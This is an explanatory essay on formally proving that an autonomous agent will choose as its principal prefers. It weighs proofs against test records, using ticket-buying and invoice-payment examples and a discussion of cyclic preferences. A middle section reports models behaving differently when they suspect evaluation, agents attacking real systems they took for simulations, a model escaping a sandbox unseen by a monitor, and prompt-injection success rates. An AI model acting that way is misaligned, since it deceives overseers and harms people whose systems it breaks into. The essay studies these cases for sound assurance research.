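# Proving that an autonomous agent will act on its principal's preferences before delegating to it

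## What would it mean to prove that an agent will choose as its principal prefers?

An agent here is a system that chooses and carries out actions without approval of each one, and its principal is the person or organisation it acts for. Software agents now buy services, send documents and make payments for their principals. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) notes that these agents become more useful as they receive more authority. A principal who approved every step would lose much of the point of delegating. Training an agent to follow instructions makes it more likely to comply but does not guarantee that it will.

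Most principals rely on a record of good behaviour. Formal verification is meant to provide stronger assurance by proving logically that a system, as modelled, meets its specification in every case the model allows. Applied to an agent's choices, such a proof would let a principal know before delegating that, under stated assumptions, the agent will choose as the principal prefers.

### An agent that buys train tickets

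Suppose a principal who travels to meetings leaves the booking to an agent. For each trip, the agent can buy a fixed ticket for €40, which is worthless if the meeting moves, or a flexible ticket for €90, which is valid on any day that month. Either kind may be sold out, but the agent can always ask the principal and wait for a reply. The principal's calendar marks each meeting as confirmed or provisional.

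In the proof, a preference relation represents the principal's wishes. It specifies, for pairs of options, which is at least as good as the other for the principal. The principal prefers one option to another if the first is at least as good as the second and the second is not at least as good as the first. When a meeting is confirmed, this principal prefers the fixed ticket to the flexible one, and the flexible one to having the agent ask a question. When the meeting is provisional, the principal prefers the flexible ticket to a question, and a question to the fixed ticket.

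A choice function represents the agent's behaviour. It is a rule that gives, for every set of available options, the option or options the agent would take. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) also requires the rule to return only options from the set, and at least one if the set has any. The ticket buyer's rule is to buy a fixed ticket if the meeting is confirmed and one is on sale, otherwise to buy a flexible ticket if there is one, and otherwise to ask.

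A choice is preference-consistent if the principal prefers no other available option to it. The specification is the precise statement, in a formal language, that the agent has to satisfy, and for claims of this kind it has a general form:

> Under assumptions A, in every situation the model allows, the principal prefers no other available option to the one the agent takes.

In symbols, let S be the set of situations, O(s) the options available in situation s, C(s) the options the agent would take there, and y ≻ₛ x the statement that the principal prefers y to x in s. The claim is then:

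> If A holds, then for every s in S, C(s) is a non-empty subset of O(s), and there are no x in C(s) and y in O(s) such that y ≻ₛ x.

The word "non-empty" matters, because an agent that never did anything would never take a worse option than it could have.

The model is the mathematical description of the agent and its surroundings about which one gives the proof. Here it consists of the agent's rule, the two calendar marks and the four combinations of tickets that may be on sale, which makes eight situations. The assumptions are that the calendar is right, that the site sells what it lists and that the installed program really is the rule. This is what the agent does in each situation:

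| Tickets on sale | Meeting confirmed | Meeting provisional |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed and flexible | buys fixed | buys flexible |
| Fixed only | buys fixed | asks |
| Flexible only | buys flexible | buys flexible |
| Neither | asks | asks |

The last step of the proof is to compare each entry with the principal's ranking. The least obvious case is when the meeting is provisional and only fixed tickets are left. The agent asks the principal, which is correct because this principal would rather answer a question than own a ticket that may turn out worthless.

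A proof that an agent will choose as its principal prefers is stronger than a proof that it will stay within limits. Ciliberto and colleagues work through a contract in which a family's travel agency may commit at most €2,000 and book only hotels rated 7 or higher. An agent that booked a hotel rated 7 when one rated 9 was available for less would satisfy both clauses. It would still fail the test of preference-consistency if the family prefers better and cheaper hotels.

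### Every case in the model, or the cases tried

Empirical testing means running the agent on chosen or sampled cases and judging what it does. A second ticket buyer might be identical to the first except that it buys a fixed ticket whenever no flexible one is left. It would choose wrongly in one of the eight situations. If that situation comes up in one booking in 500, a trial of 100 randomly sampled bookings has about an 82% chance of missing it.

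A tester who had the table could try all eight situations, and for a program this simple that would be as good as a proof about the model. But once the model has fares in cents, hundreds of dates and several rail companies, nobody can run every case. It may still be possible to cover them all by reasoning about the rule itself.

In *How can we reason about software?*, Leroy (2021) traces this idea to a talk that Alan Turing gave in Cambridge in 1949. Turing compared checking a program with checking a long addition. Someone who has only the final total must check the whole sum at one sitting because of the carries, but someone who also has the total of each column can check the columns separately. Similarly, Turing wanted programmers to supply assertions about the states that the machine can reach, so that a checker could verify each assertion independently.

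Hoare's *An Axiomatic Basis for Computer Programming* (1969) gave proofs about programs the form "if P is true before the program runs, R will be true when it finishes". One example is a program that divides x by y by repeated subtraction. The proof establishes, for all non-negative whole numbers, that the quotient q and remainder r satisfy x = r + y × q, with r smaller than y, which no list of trial divisions could establish. Hoare contrasted proof with the usual practice of trying a program on a fair variety of cases and then believing that it will always work.

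The example also shows the danger of reading too much into a theorem. If y is 0, the program subtracts zero forever, but the theorem is still true because it covers only runs that end.

A separate tradition supplied the vocabulary for describing agents. *BDI Logics* (Meyer, Broersen and Herzig, 2015) describes how logicians took up the philosopher Michael Bratman's account of intention as a commitment, distinct from belief and desire, and built formal languages for stating that an agent believes or intends something. In the logic of Philip Cohen and Hector Levesque, an agent picks out some of the worlds it considers possible and "prefers" whatever is true in all of them, which does not involve ranking options. Oddly, this means that the agent prefers everything it believes.

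People have also long wanted to apply such methods to AI. *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2016) quotes a warning by Daniel Weld and Oren Etzioni that society will reject autonomous agents without "some credible means of making them safe". *Value Alignment Verification* (Brown, Schneider and colleagues, 2021) starts from the Asilomar AI Principles, which call for assurance that the goals and behaviour of highly autonomous systems will align with human values.

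### Coherent preferences, shared preferences and actions that follow them

"The agent has the right preferences" can mean at least three things: that its preferences are coherent, that they match the principal's, or that its actions follow them. To see the difference, suppose that the ticket buyer's program contains a ranking of its own and a separate purchasing routine that ought to take the top available option. (Philosophers disagree about whether a machine can have preferences in any fuller sense. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that some restrict them to beings with states of mind, while others identify them by the part they play in producing behaviour.)

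An agent can have coherent preferences that differ from its principal's, and it can fail to act on them. Suppose an agent always ranks a fixed ticket first, a flexible ticket second and asking a question last, whatever the calendar shows. This ranking is complete and has no cycles, but it differs from the principal's ranking for provisional meetings. If a fault in the purchasing routine then makes the agent buy whichever ticket the site lists first, its preferences remain coherent, but its actions no longer follow them.

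An agent whose preferences match its principal's may have incoherent preferences, because the principal's may be incoherent. Someone might prefer the fixed ticket to the flexible one because it is cheaper, prefer the flexible one to a question from the agent because it saves a phone call, and prefer a question to the fixed ticket because asking is safer. An agent that copies this ranking matches its principal perfectly. But when both tickets are on sale, it will prefer another available option to whichever one it chooses, so its actions cannot follow its preferences.

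Suppose an agent with the same circular ranking works for a principal who has the ordinary preferences for a confirmed meeting, and books on a line that never sells both kinds of ticket at once. Its choices never reveal the circularity. The agent buys a flexible ticket rather than ask, and asks rather than buy a fixed one, as its ranking requires. Its actions follow its preferences, but those preferences are neither coherent nor the principal's, so the principal has to answer questions about €40 tickets that the agent should have bought without asking.

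Researchers who formalise these claims treat them separately. *From Axioms to Algorithms* (2025) defines an AI system with aligned preferences in the proof assistant Lean, a program that checks each step of a proof written in a formal language. The system's preferences must obey the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, a standard set of coherence conditions for ranking gambles. A separate condition requires the system to respect clear human preferences, though the human's own preferences need not obey the axioms.

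Brown and colleagues show that we learn little from knowing only that an agent's actions follow its preferences. They describe values with a reward function, which assigns a number to each state of the world, and call an agent rational if it always acts to maximise its expected total reward. If an agent's reward is zero in every state, any behaviour is rational. For example, a ticket buyer that is indifferent between all three options follows its preferences whichever one it buys.

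Their definition of alignment therefore uses the human's reward function. An agent is aligned to within ε if, from every state, its expected reward under the human's function is at most ε below the best achievable. Alignment is exact when ε is zero. For exact alignment, it is enough that any behaviour optimal under the agent's reward function is also optimal under the human's. The two functions need not be identical, since infinitely many reward functions make the same behaviour optimal.

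The general claim about the ticket buyer concerns only the principal's preferences and the agent's choices, not the agent's own preferences. One way to prove it is to show that the agent shares the principal's ranking and acts on it, but the eight-case proof did not require the agent to have a ranking. Coherent preferences matter mainly on the principal's side, because if the principal's ranking is circular, there may be no option that passes.

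### Where the statement can fall short of the hope

The ranking in the proof may not match the principal's. The principal might pay a good deal to avoid changing trains at midnight, but if nobody wrote that down, the agent will buy the cheap ticket with the midnight change and still meet its specification. Engineers separate verification ("Did I build the system right?") from validation ("Did I build the right system?"), a distinction that *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) retains. A specification is adequate if meeting it secures what the principal wants, and the proof does not establish that. In *Retrospective*, written forty years after his 1969 paper, Hoare conceded that verification cannot protect against errors in the specification.

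The running program may also differ from the one in the model. Hoare's 1969 paper gives the example of a machine whose only whole numbers are 0, 1, 2 and 3. Depending on how the machine handles overflow, 2 + 3 has no result, equals 3, or equals 1, and the same basic axioms of arithmetic hold in all three designs. If 2 + 3 equals 1, a ticket-buying agent that adds a booking fee to each fare could mistake the most expensive ticket for the cheapest. A trained agent may differ much more from its model, because there may be no short rule to put in the model.

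An agent can share its principal's preferences and act on them but still make a bad choice because its information is wrong. For example, it might buy a fixed ticket because the calendar still marks the meeting as confirmed, when the organiser has moved it. Fidelity is the condition that the model's state correctly describes the world while the agent acts.

In *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems*, Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2018) respond to this difficulty by proving a weaker kind of statement. They prove that "the agent never believes that something bad happens" rather than that "nothing bad ever happens", where an agent's beliefs are the information its program holds. They use model checking, which automatically searches every reachable state of a model for a violation, and try every combination of inputs that the agent might receive, so they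 don't need a detailed model of the surroundings. They note that their guarantees therefore cover the system's decisions but not its external effects.

Finally, the range of situations may be too narrow. The table has no row for a strike, a rail pass or an email that instructs the agent to buy ten tickets, so the proof doesn't cover those cases. Widening the range makes the claim more useful but much harder to satisfy. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (Herrmann, Qian and colleagues, 2025) studies the extreme case, in which a principal would hand over any decision problem to the agent. It assumes that both parties maximise expected utility. Given a few further conditions, it proves that such a principal must come to agree with the agent's preferences between acts after learning the agent's beliefs and values.

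Delegation over a narrow range requires less. In one of their examples, the principal thinks there is a 50% chance of rain and will be able to buy a bet that pays 1 if it rains, at a price not yet known. The agent will estimate the chance of rain at either 60% or 40%. The principal considers these estimates far too cautious and believes that rain is certain if the agent's estimate is 60% and impossible if it is 40%. Delegating is then at least as good as deciding alone at every price. Yet at a price of 0.9, an agent whose estimate is 60% would refuse a bet that the principal would want to take if it knew that estimate.

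An agent can be worth trusting with a narrow task even if it makes some choices that its principal would reverse. A proof that the agent chooses as its principal prefers throughout that task would rule out those choices, provided that the proof ranks options by what the principal would want after learning the agent's estimate.

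## When is a good test record too little to hand over an action?

A principal who lets an agent book train tickets can manage without a proof. A wrong ticket costs less than €100, the principal soon notices it, and they can take the job back after a few bad bookings. When mistakes are harder to bear or notice, principals have reason to want more than a good test record.

### Settings where people want more than a record

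Some actions can't be undone. *Toward a Science of Intent* (Armesto and Kolb, 2026) describes an agent that rebooks a business trip. It may place a hold on a fare without asking, since it can release the hold later, but it needs approval to buy a ticket outside the company's limits. The more severe the action, the more confident Armesto and Kolb want the agent to be that it has understood the request and has the authority to act.

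In *Trust Is Not a Score*, Zabolotnii (2026) considers an agent that prepares a medication order from an out-of-date list of the patient's medicines. The agent's high average on past orders does not protect this patient, and Zabolotnii argues that the stale list should block the order whatever the agent's score. In a set of 174 cases constructed for coding agents, a rule that added up warning signs and acted on the total let through 56 of the 63 actions it should have blocked. Retuning the rule in hindsight fixed this. A stricter rule that required every check to pass still let through 35 of 79 planted faults in a fresh set of cases, because nobody had written checks for those faults.

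An agent may also act so often that even a tiny failure rate produces many failures. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a search through about 481 million records of work by Anthropic's Claude language models. If one in a million had gone badly wrong, there would have been about 481 serious failures.

In civil aviation, failures are rare but can kill everyone on board. Johnson and Butler of NASA concluded in *Design for Validation* that life-critical uses of computers demand formal mathematical methods, and that these methods are practical only if engineers design the system with verification in mind. DO-178C, the industry's standard for airborne software, now has a supplement, DO-333, on using formal methods to meet some of the standard's verification objectives.

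Aircraft also leave no time for human approval. Flight-control software handles ten or more inputs a second, or at least 360,000 on a ten-hour flight. The ticket buyer can ask a question and wait, but an aircraft has to keep flying while someone considers a rudder movement. Reviewers can fall behind on slower work too. Zabolotnii therefore counts human review as available only if a qualified reviewer can finish before the deadline, and otherwise requires the agent to hold or stop.

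A good test record is weaker evidence when an adversary can choose the cases an agent faces. Agents that read web pages and emails may come across instructions that an attacker has planted there. The security company Gray Swan tried 15 such attacks on leading language models. According to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluations less often*, the success rate was 94.3% against the most vulnerable model and 2.3% against the most resistant. At the lower rate, an attacker with 30 independent attempts would still have about an even chance of succeeding at least once. The Common Criteria, an international standard for evaluating the security of computer products, reserves its highest assurance level, EAL7, for products with a formally verified design.

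A company that hires an agent usually relies on tests by the agent's developer, which may have interests of its own, or by outside evaluators who need the developer's cooperation. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) describes an imbalance of power between such evaluators and AI companies, along with potential conflicts of interest. By contrast, a principal who accepts a proof's specification and assumptions can check its reasoning without trusting whoever wrote it.

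### How small the chance of failure has to be

Suppose an agent pays a company's invoices. Each correct payment saves €2 of a clerk's time, but once in a while the agent might send €2 million to a fraudster, and the company would never recover the money.

Let b be the gain from a good action, L the loss from a failure and p the probability of failure. The expected value of delegating one action is then:

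> (1 − p)b − pL

A risk-neutral principal cares only about average gains and losses. If keeping the job in-house counts as zero, such a principal delegates when this value is positive, which means when:

> p < b / (b + L)

With b = 2 and L = 2,000,000, the threshold is 2/2,000,002, or almost exactly one failure in a million payments. Being able to reverse a payment lowers L, which raises the threshold. If the bank could recover all but €200 of a wrong payment, the agent could fail about once in a hundred payments and still be worth using.

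Few companies are risk-neutral about €2 million. If p is one in a million, an agent that makes a million payments has a 63% chance of causing at least one such loss. A company that would go bankrupt from such a loss should want a much lower p, because after bankruptcy it would get none of the later savings.

### What a clean record establishes

Suppose that the agent handles n test invoices without a failure. If it fails with probability p on each one, independently, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − p)ⁿ. (The 82% chance of missing the ticket buyer's fault came from the same formula.) To find which values of p the record rules out with 95% confidence, set this chance to 5%:

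> (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05
>
> n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3
>
> p ≈ 3/n, because ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small

By what statisticians call the rule of three, an agent with a failure rate above 3/n would pass n tests without a failure less than 5% of the time. After 10,000 tests without a failure, the bound is 3 in 10,000. The agent may be flawless, but its record is also compatible with 300 failures in a million payments, which would cost the company €600 million to save €2 million.

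Lowering the bound on the failure rate to one in a million takes about 3 million tests without a failure, or about 4.7 million if the agent fails once. A thousand copies of the agent, each spending a minute per invoice, could finish 3 million tests in just over two days. But a person who judged one result a minute for 1,800 hours a year would need about 28 years to get through them.

Engineers of life-critical systems have aimed for far lower failure rates. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli, also of NASA, considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. It would run for an average of about 10 billion hours, or over a million years, before failing. If engineers tested 10,000 copies at once, they would wait an average of 114 years for the first failure.

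Repairing faults as they appear doesn't shorten the wait enough. In one experiment, a program's chance of failure per input fell from 98% after the first repair to less than 0.1% after the sixth. Butler and Finelli later extrapolated this trend and calculated that the program would need 23 repairs to meet the target, and that finding the last of those bugs would take about 340,000 years.

Redundancy can make failures rarer, but it helps less when the redundant systems tend to fail on the same inputs. Suppose three teams write the same program separately, each version fails on one input in a million, and the system goes with the majority. If the failures are independent, two or more versions will fail together on only about three inputs in a trillion. But when John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs, the versions failed together much more often than independence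 would predict. A principal who has one language model check another's payments faces the same problem, because a checker that misses the same errors as the first model will approve its bad payments.

Butler and Finelli's pessimism concerns real-time systems. Their formula is much kinder to a system that makes few decisions and that engineers can test quickly. The following times assume the same one-in-a-billion target and a tenth of a second per test:

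| Decisions in use | Expected test time until the first failure |
|---|---|
| 10 a second | 1.14 million years |
| 1 a minute | 1,900 years |
| 1 an hour | 31.7 years |
| 1 a day | 1.32 years |
| 1 a month | 16 days |

A language model that needed a minute for each decision would take 600 times as long, though its tester could run many copies at once.

At these levels of reliability, nobody can measure whether formally verified programs fail less often than others. Butler and Finelli therefore thought that the choice between methods had to rest on extrapolation or non-experimental reasoning.

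Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion about testing in the same year, by asking what a rational person should believe after a clean record. In a simple version of the argument, the principal first considers every failure rate from 0 to 1 equally likely. After n clean tests, the probability that the next m actions also go well is (n + 1)/(n + m + 1). A record of 10,000 clean payments therefore gives only about an even chance of another 10,000. Littlewood wrote in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* that the levels of reliability anyone can claim with scientific justification are "relatively modest". IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related electronic systems, recommends statistical testing. But *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* points out that the standard also acknowledges that demonstrating ultra-high reliability this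 way is very difficult.

One reply is that principals rarely start from such ignorance. If every failure rate is equally likely at the start, the chance that the next payment fails after n clean tests is 1/(n + 2), so a risk-neutral principal needs about a million clean tests. Now suppose the principal has studied the agent's code and thinks there is a 50% chance that it contains no faults. If it does contain faults, every failure rate is again equally likely. The chance that the next payment fails is then 1/(n + 2)², and about 1,000 clean tests are enough.

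Most of this saving comes from assuming that a faulty agent would probably fail often and so be caught early. Suppose instead that a faulty agent would fail on one payment in 100,000, perhaps when a supplier's name contains an unusual character. A thousand clean tests would barely lower the principal's estimate of the chance of failure, which would stay at about five in a million. Lowering it to one in a million would take about 220,000 clean tests. Prior knowledge still helps a great deal, but the principal has to know something about the kinds of fault the agent might have.

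Knowing an agent's structure can reduce the number of tests needed even further. Eight tests were enough for the ticket buyer, and a short series of tests also amounts to a proof for some trained agents.

### Tests that differ from the job

The rule of three holds only if the tests are independent and representative of the job. Suppose a tester produces 10,000 invoices by changing the names and dates in 100 templates. If the agent always treats invoices from the same template alike, the tester has in effect run only 100 tests. The upper bound on the failure rate is then 3% rather than 0.03%.

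Conditions may also change after testing. An agent might pass 3 million tests without an error, and then a supplier might start sending invoices in a format that none of the tests included. If these make up 1% of invoices and the agent gets them all wrong, it will fail 10,000 times in a million payments. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies the risk of losing control of AI systems, told NPR that it is very hard to make sure that test results are informative about settings that weren't tested. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes tests as proxies, because nobody can test a language model in every environment it might meet.

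Unlike flight computers, language models often suspect that they are being tested. The UK government's AI Security Institute, which examines language models before their release, warns in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several of the properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening. In 96% of the episodes in one pre-release test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控* (2026), a Chinese news report on the institute's findings.

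Suppose, pessimistically, that an agent behaves well whenever it suspects a test, and that its behaviour in the 4% of tests it doesn't suspect is typical of its behaviour at work. Only 120,000 of three million clean tests would then count as evidence of how it behaves at work. The upper bound on its failure rate would be 25 in a million, and the principal would need 75 million clean tests to lower it to one in a million.

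An agent may also suspect it is being tested and behave no differently. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026), a writer using the name cheema distinguishes recognising a test from acting on that recognition. Anthropic's automated review linked an internal sense of being tested to a concrete choice in 43% of its audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2 and 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. But cheema complains that Anthropic published little or nothing about how much those choices changed, or in which direction.

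Surprisingly, a model can behave worse in a test than in real use. Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen of OpenAI compared how six language models responded to warnings in a safety test and in similar situations from real use of Codex, OpenAI's programming tool. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) reports that all six respected warnings less often in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points. Depending on the model, their written reasoning mentioned being tested in 57.0% to 83.7% of test runs, but in only 4.6% to 23.5% of real cases.

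The agents' guesses about the purpose of the test seem to have mattered more than the suspicion itself. Agents that correctly guessed that the test was about respecting warnings respected them 61.3% of the time. Those that thought it was about resisting malicious instructions did so only 22.8% of the time, perhaps because they took the warning for an attacker's trick. Hsu and Arnesen could match test cases to real ones only approximately. Still, the language models that did better in the test also tended to do better in real use, so OpenAI considers the test useful for comparing them. But a principal whose threshold is one failure in a million needs to know the actual failure rate, not just how the models rank.

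An agent can also mistake real systems for a test. Anthropic assessed four incidents in which agents broke into outsiders' real systems during cybersecurity exercises. The agents had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected. Anthropic found that they tended to dismiss or misread evidence that their surroundings were real. Its pre-release tests had not revealed misbehaviour this serious, and it calls designing representative tests an open research problem. It also considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody has told the agent to attack anything.

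AISI had a similar incident in its own testing. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, re-created the situation and found that the agent often attacked even in cases where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. They advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the agent's reasoning describes the situation as a simulation.

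A proof covers runs that nobody has tried, so it doesn't matter whether the agent can recognise a test. Yet a proof might have failed in these incidents too. Anyone proving that the agents would attack only simulated systems would probably have relied on the assumption in the instructions that the agents couldn't reach any others. The proof would then have lacked fidelity, because its model described a world without an internet connection.

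Principals can also monitor an agent after delegating to it, but this is becoming less reliable. AISI asked language models to break out of a sandbox, a closed environment that limits what an agent can reach, while a monitor checked only their actions. In the least protected sandbox, Mythos 5.2 refused in 64% of episodes. In the rest, it escaped unnoticed 45% of the time, compared with less than 15% for earlier language models. AISI tested a pre-release version without its usual safeguards, and it still considers monitoring useful, especially where misbehaviour is hard to hide. For an irreversible payment, however, the monitor has to detect a problem before the money is sent.

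### The case for delegating without proof

Patients let doctors operate on them without proof that the doctors will choose well. Herrmann and colleagues begin with cases like this, in which people rely on doctors who spend less time on them than they would like, and on financial advisers whose fees they would rather not pay, because the experts' competence outweighs the difference in aims. On this view, delegation is a decision under uncertainty like any other, and a principal who insists on proof will turn down many delegations worth making.

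Their account describes an agent by its accuracy (how good its beliefs are), its alignment (how closely its aims match the principal's) and its reach (what options it has). The principal may be uncertain about all three. To compare deciding alone with delegating, they treat each decision as a choice to accept or refuse a gamble. A mistake is to accept a gamble that loses or refuse one that would have won. The principal calculates the loss, which is the average amount at stake in mistakes, and the gain, which is the average winnings from gambles rightly accepted. Both averages are weighted by how likely each gamble and outcome is. The net score is the loss minus the gain, so lower is better. The principal should delegate if the agent's score on the gambles it would face is no higher than the principal's score on the gambles the principal would face.

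One of their examples isolates the effect of reach, the range of options an agent can come across. A principal can come across three boxes, each equally likely. The first contains −6, 3 or 9, the second −8, −4 or 12, and the third −10, 2 or 3. The principal opens a box if its average content is not negative, and so opens the first two and leaves the third. An agent has the same beliefs, aims and rule, but can also come across a box that contains 1, 2, 3 or 4 and one that always contains 5. The principal's score is −0.11 and the agent's is −1.57, and the agent's lower score favours delegation. The principal wins an average of 0.67 per box when acting alone and 1.90 through the agent, and so would still come out ahead if the agent kept 1 per box.

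Better information doesn't always make up for different aims. In another example, a box contains −5, 3 or 8 with equal probability, and a principal who always opens it wins 2 on average. The agent learns one value that is not in the box, but its own payoff from opening is either 4 higher or 3 lower than the principal's, with equal probability. It opens the box only when it expects to gain. Over the 12 equally likely combinations, a principal who delegates would win 1.92 on average, slightly less than the 2 from deciding alone.

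The paper's example of a worthwhile but misaligned adviser does not work as stated. A box contains −$400, $25, $100 or $225, so a principal acting alone would leave it shut. Herrmann and colleagues recommend paying a risk-averse agent $50 to rule out one value and then deciding. But the principal can do no better with that information than to open the box only when the agent has ruled out the −$400. This brings in about $29 on average, less than the $50 fee. The general point still holds, since an adviser who used the information that way and charged $20 would be worth hiring.

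The invoice sum counted the in-house alternative as zero, which amounts to assuming that clerks never send €2 million to a fraudster. If they do so once in 100,000 payments, the agent is the better choice as long as it fails fewer than about 11 times in a million, and about 270,000 tests without a failure would show that with 95% confidence. A company that makes a million payments a year also forgoes €2 million in savings for each year it waits for a proof, and bears any losses that the agent would have prevented.

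Those who want proof can answer that agents differ from doctors. A surgeon treats one patient at a time, among colleagues who may notice a bad habit. A company can run thousands of copies of one agent, all with the same fault, and a fraudster who finds it can exploit every copy in an afternoon. The public also has long experience of how doctors fail, but developers replace language models within months, which leaves little time to learn how each one fails. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), the technical report behind AISI's findings, states that developers cannot yet guarantee that frontier AI systems will always behave as intended.

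Herrmann and colleagues suggest that a principal could delegate repeatedly, observe the results and gradually learn when delegation is worthwhile. In their preliminary simulations, a standard learning method converged on the best policy. But they concede that trial and error helps less as the stakes rise. A principal who can't risk a single failure has to choose a value for p in advance, and the paper's calculation takes that value as an input.

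Sometimes the principal can reduce L instead. If the company lets the agent pay up to €2,000 and sends larger invoices to a clerk, the threshold rises to about one in a thousand, and 3,000 independent, representative and clean tests are enough to meet it. A fraudster could still send a thousand small invoices, so the company also needs a limit on the daily total. A program would enforce both limits through runtime checks on each proposed action before the agent carries it out. These checks must never fail, but proving that a short program compares a payment with a limit correctly is far easier than proving that the agent recognises a fraudulent invoice.

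## How are preferences written so that a proof can use them?

A spending limit is easy to put into a proof because it is a single number. A ranking is harder because people usually state their preferences as rules of thumb, and a rule that sounds sensible may not produce a ranking.

### From a ranking to a specification

The notation x ≽ y means that x is at least as good as y for the principal (weak preference), and x ≻ y means, as before, that the principal prefers x to y (strict preference). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preference Logic* (2025) also defines indifference, written x ∼ y, as the case where both x ≽ y and y ≽ x hold.

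A preference relation ≽ is complete if, for any two options, at least one is at least as good as the other. It is transitive if x ≽ y and y ≽ z always imply x ≽ z.

Call a set of available options a menu. An option is maximal in a menu if the principal strictly prefers nothing else on it. The set of maximal options in a menu S is:

> M(S) = {x in S : there is no y in S with y ≻ x}

With C as the agent's choice function, the general claim about the ticket buyer becomes:

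> For every non-empty menu S, C(S) is non-empty and C(S) ⊆ M(S).

One ranking now has to serve for every menu. Specifications of this kind often include a consistency condition, which is that dropping options the agent would not take must not change what it takes:

> If C(S) ⊆ T ⊆ S, then C(T) = C(S).

An agent breaks this condition if it books a window seat when window, aisle and middle seats are free, but switches to the aisle once the middle seat is taken. If strict preference is transitive and menus are finite, an agent that takes exactly the maximal options satisfies the condition, because every option it rejects is worse than some maximal one.

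The condition makes sense only if the menu carries no information. Suppose a rail company offers refundable tickets only when it expects a strike. Seeing them on the site is then a reason to avoid the cheapest ticket, even for someone who would never buy a refundable one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Preferences* reports a defence of two similar conditions along these lines, but questions whether anyone can tell which menus carry information without already relying on such conditions.

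### A rule that no agent can follow

Suppose a rail company sells three tickets for the same train:

| Ticket | Price | Changes allowed |
|---|---|---|
| A | €100 | none |
| B | €150 | one |
| C | €200 | any number, free |

The principal tells the agent to take the more flexible ticket if it costs at most €60 more, and otherwise the cheaper one. B costs €50 more than A, so B beats A. C costs €50 more than B, so C beats B. But C costs €100 more than A, so A beats C:

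> B ≻ A, C ≻ B and A ≻ C

The rule selects one ticket whenever two are on sale. When all three are on sale, the principal prefers some other ticket to each of them, so M({A, B, C}) is empty. The specification then requires the agent to choose from an empty set, so no agent can be proved to meet it.

Formalising the rule exposes this before the agent buys anything. With finitely many options, every non-empty menu has a maximal option exactly when strict preference has no cycles. If a menu has no maximal option, we can start at any option in it and keep moving to one the principal strictly prefers. Because the menu is finite, we must eventually return to an option we have already visited, which completes a cycle. Conversely, the options in a cycle form a menu with no maximal option. A short program can therefore search the ranking for cycles and list the tickets involved.

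Testing could easily miss the problem. Suppose the agent goes down the list of tickets, remembers its favourite so far, and replaces it whenever the next ticket beats it. With these three tickets, it always buys the one listed last. On a site that sorts tickets from cheapest to most expensive, it would buy C every time, and its choices would look consistent. If the site reversed the order, it would buy A.

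A seller could also exploit the cycle. *From Axioms to Algorithms* calls this a money pump. Suppose each exchange carries a €1 fee. Starting from A, the agent would pay €51 to exchange it for B and another €51 to exchange B for C, then accept a €99 refund to go back to A. The principal would end up with the original ticket and €3 less.

There are several ways to repair the rule, and they lead to different purchases:

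| Repair | A and B on sale | B and C on sale | A and C on sale | All three on sale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apply the €60 limit to the cheapest ticket on sale | B | C | A | B |
| Value one change at €60 and free changes at €120 | B | C | C | C |
| Stay under €160 if possible, then take the most flexible | B | B | A | B |
| Have no preference between A and C | B | C | A or C | C |
| Accept any ticket in a cycle | B | C | A | A, B or C |

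Comparing every ticket with the cheapest one preserves all three of the principal's original verdicts. But it breaks the consistency condition, because an agent that would buy B from the full menu switches to C when A sells out. The principal may want this switch if they mind paying far more than the lowest fare. In that case, the specification needs a separate ranking for each menu.

Putting a price on flexibility avoids cycles because it ranks tickets by a single number. Subtracting the fare from the value of the changes gives −100 for A, −90 for B and −80 for C. The principal then has to give up the preference for A over C, because someone who would pay €50 for the first change and €50 for the rest must be willing to pay €100 for both. If free changes are worth only €90, the order becomes B, A, C, and the principal gives up the preference for C over B instead.

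The €160 ceiling is an example of what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls a priority base, an ordered list of properties in which earlier ones always outweigh later ones. Such a list also never produces a cycle, but it is crude near the boundary because a price rise from €159 to €161 would make B lose to A.

Withdrawing the preference between A and C leaves C as the only maximal ticket on the full menu. But if B sells out, both A and C become acceptable, so this repair also breaks the consistency condition.

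In *Preference-based choice functions*, Hansson looked for a general way to derive reasonable choices from any preference relation, including incomplete and cyclic ones. One simple rule with this aim is to accept every ticket in a cycle. The agent can then meet the specification, but a proof that it does would not show which of the three tickets it will buy.

### Preferences that leave the choice open

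A principal's preferences may also be incomplete rather than contradictory. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that people often neither have nor need complete preferences in everyday cases. Someone choosing among five tickets only needs to know that they prefer one of them to the other four. In *Decision theoretic foundations for axioms of rational preference*, Hansson argues that guiding a single decision requires much less than completeness and transitivity.

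Difficulties arise when no option is at least as good as all the others. Suppose two trains cost the same. One is direct but leaves at 6:00, and the other leaves at 9:00 but requires a change. The principal has never compared an early start with a change of trains. Both trains are maximal, because the principal prefers neither to the other. But neither is best, since a best option must be at least as good as every other option. (If preferences are complete, the maximal options and the best options are the same.) An agent that must take a maximal option may book either train, but one that must take a best option can't book anything.

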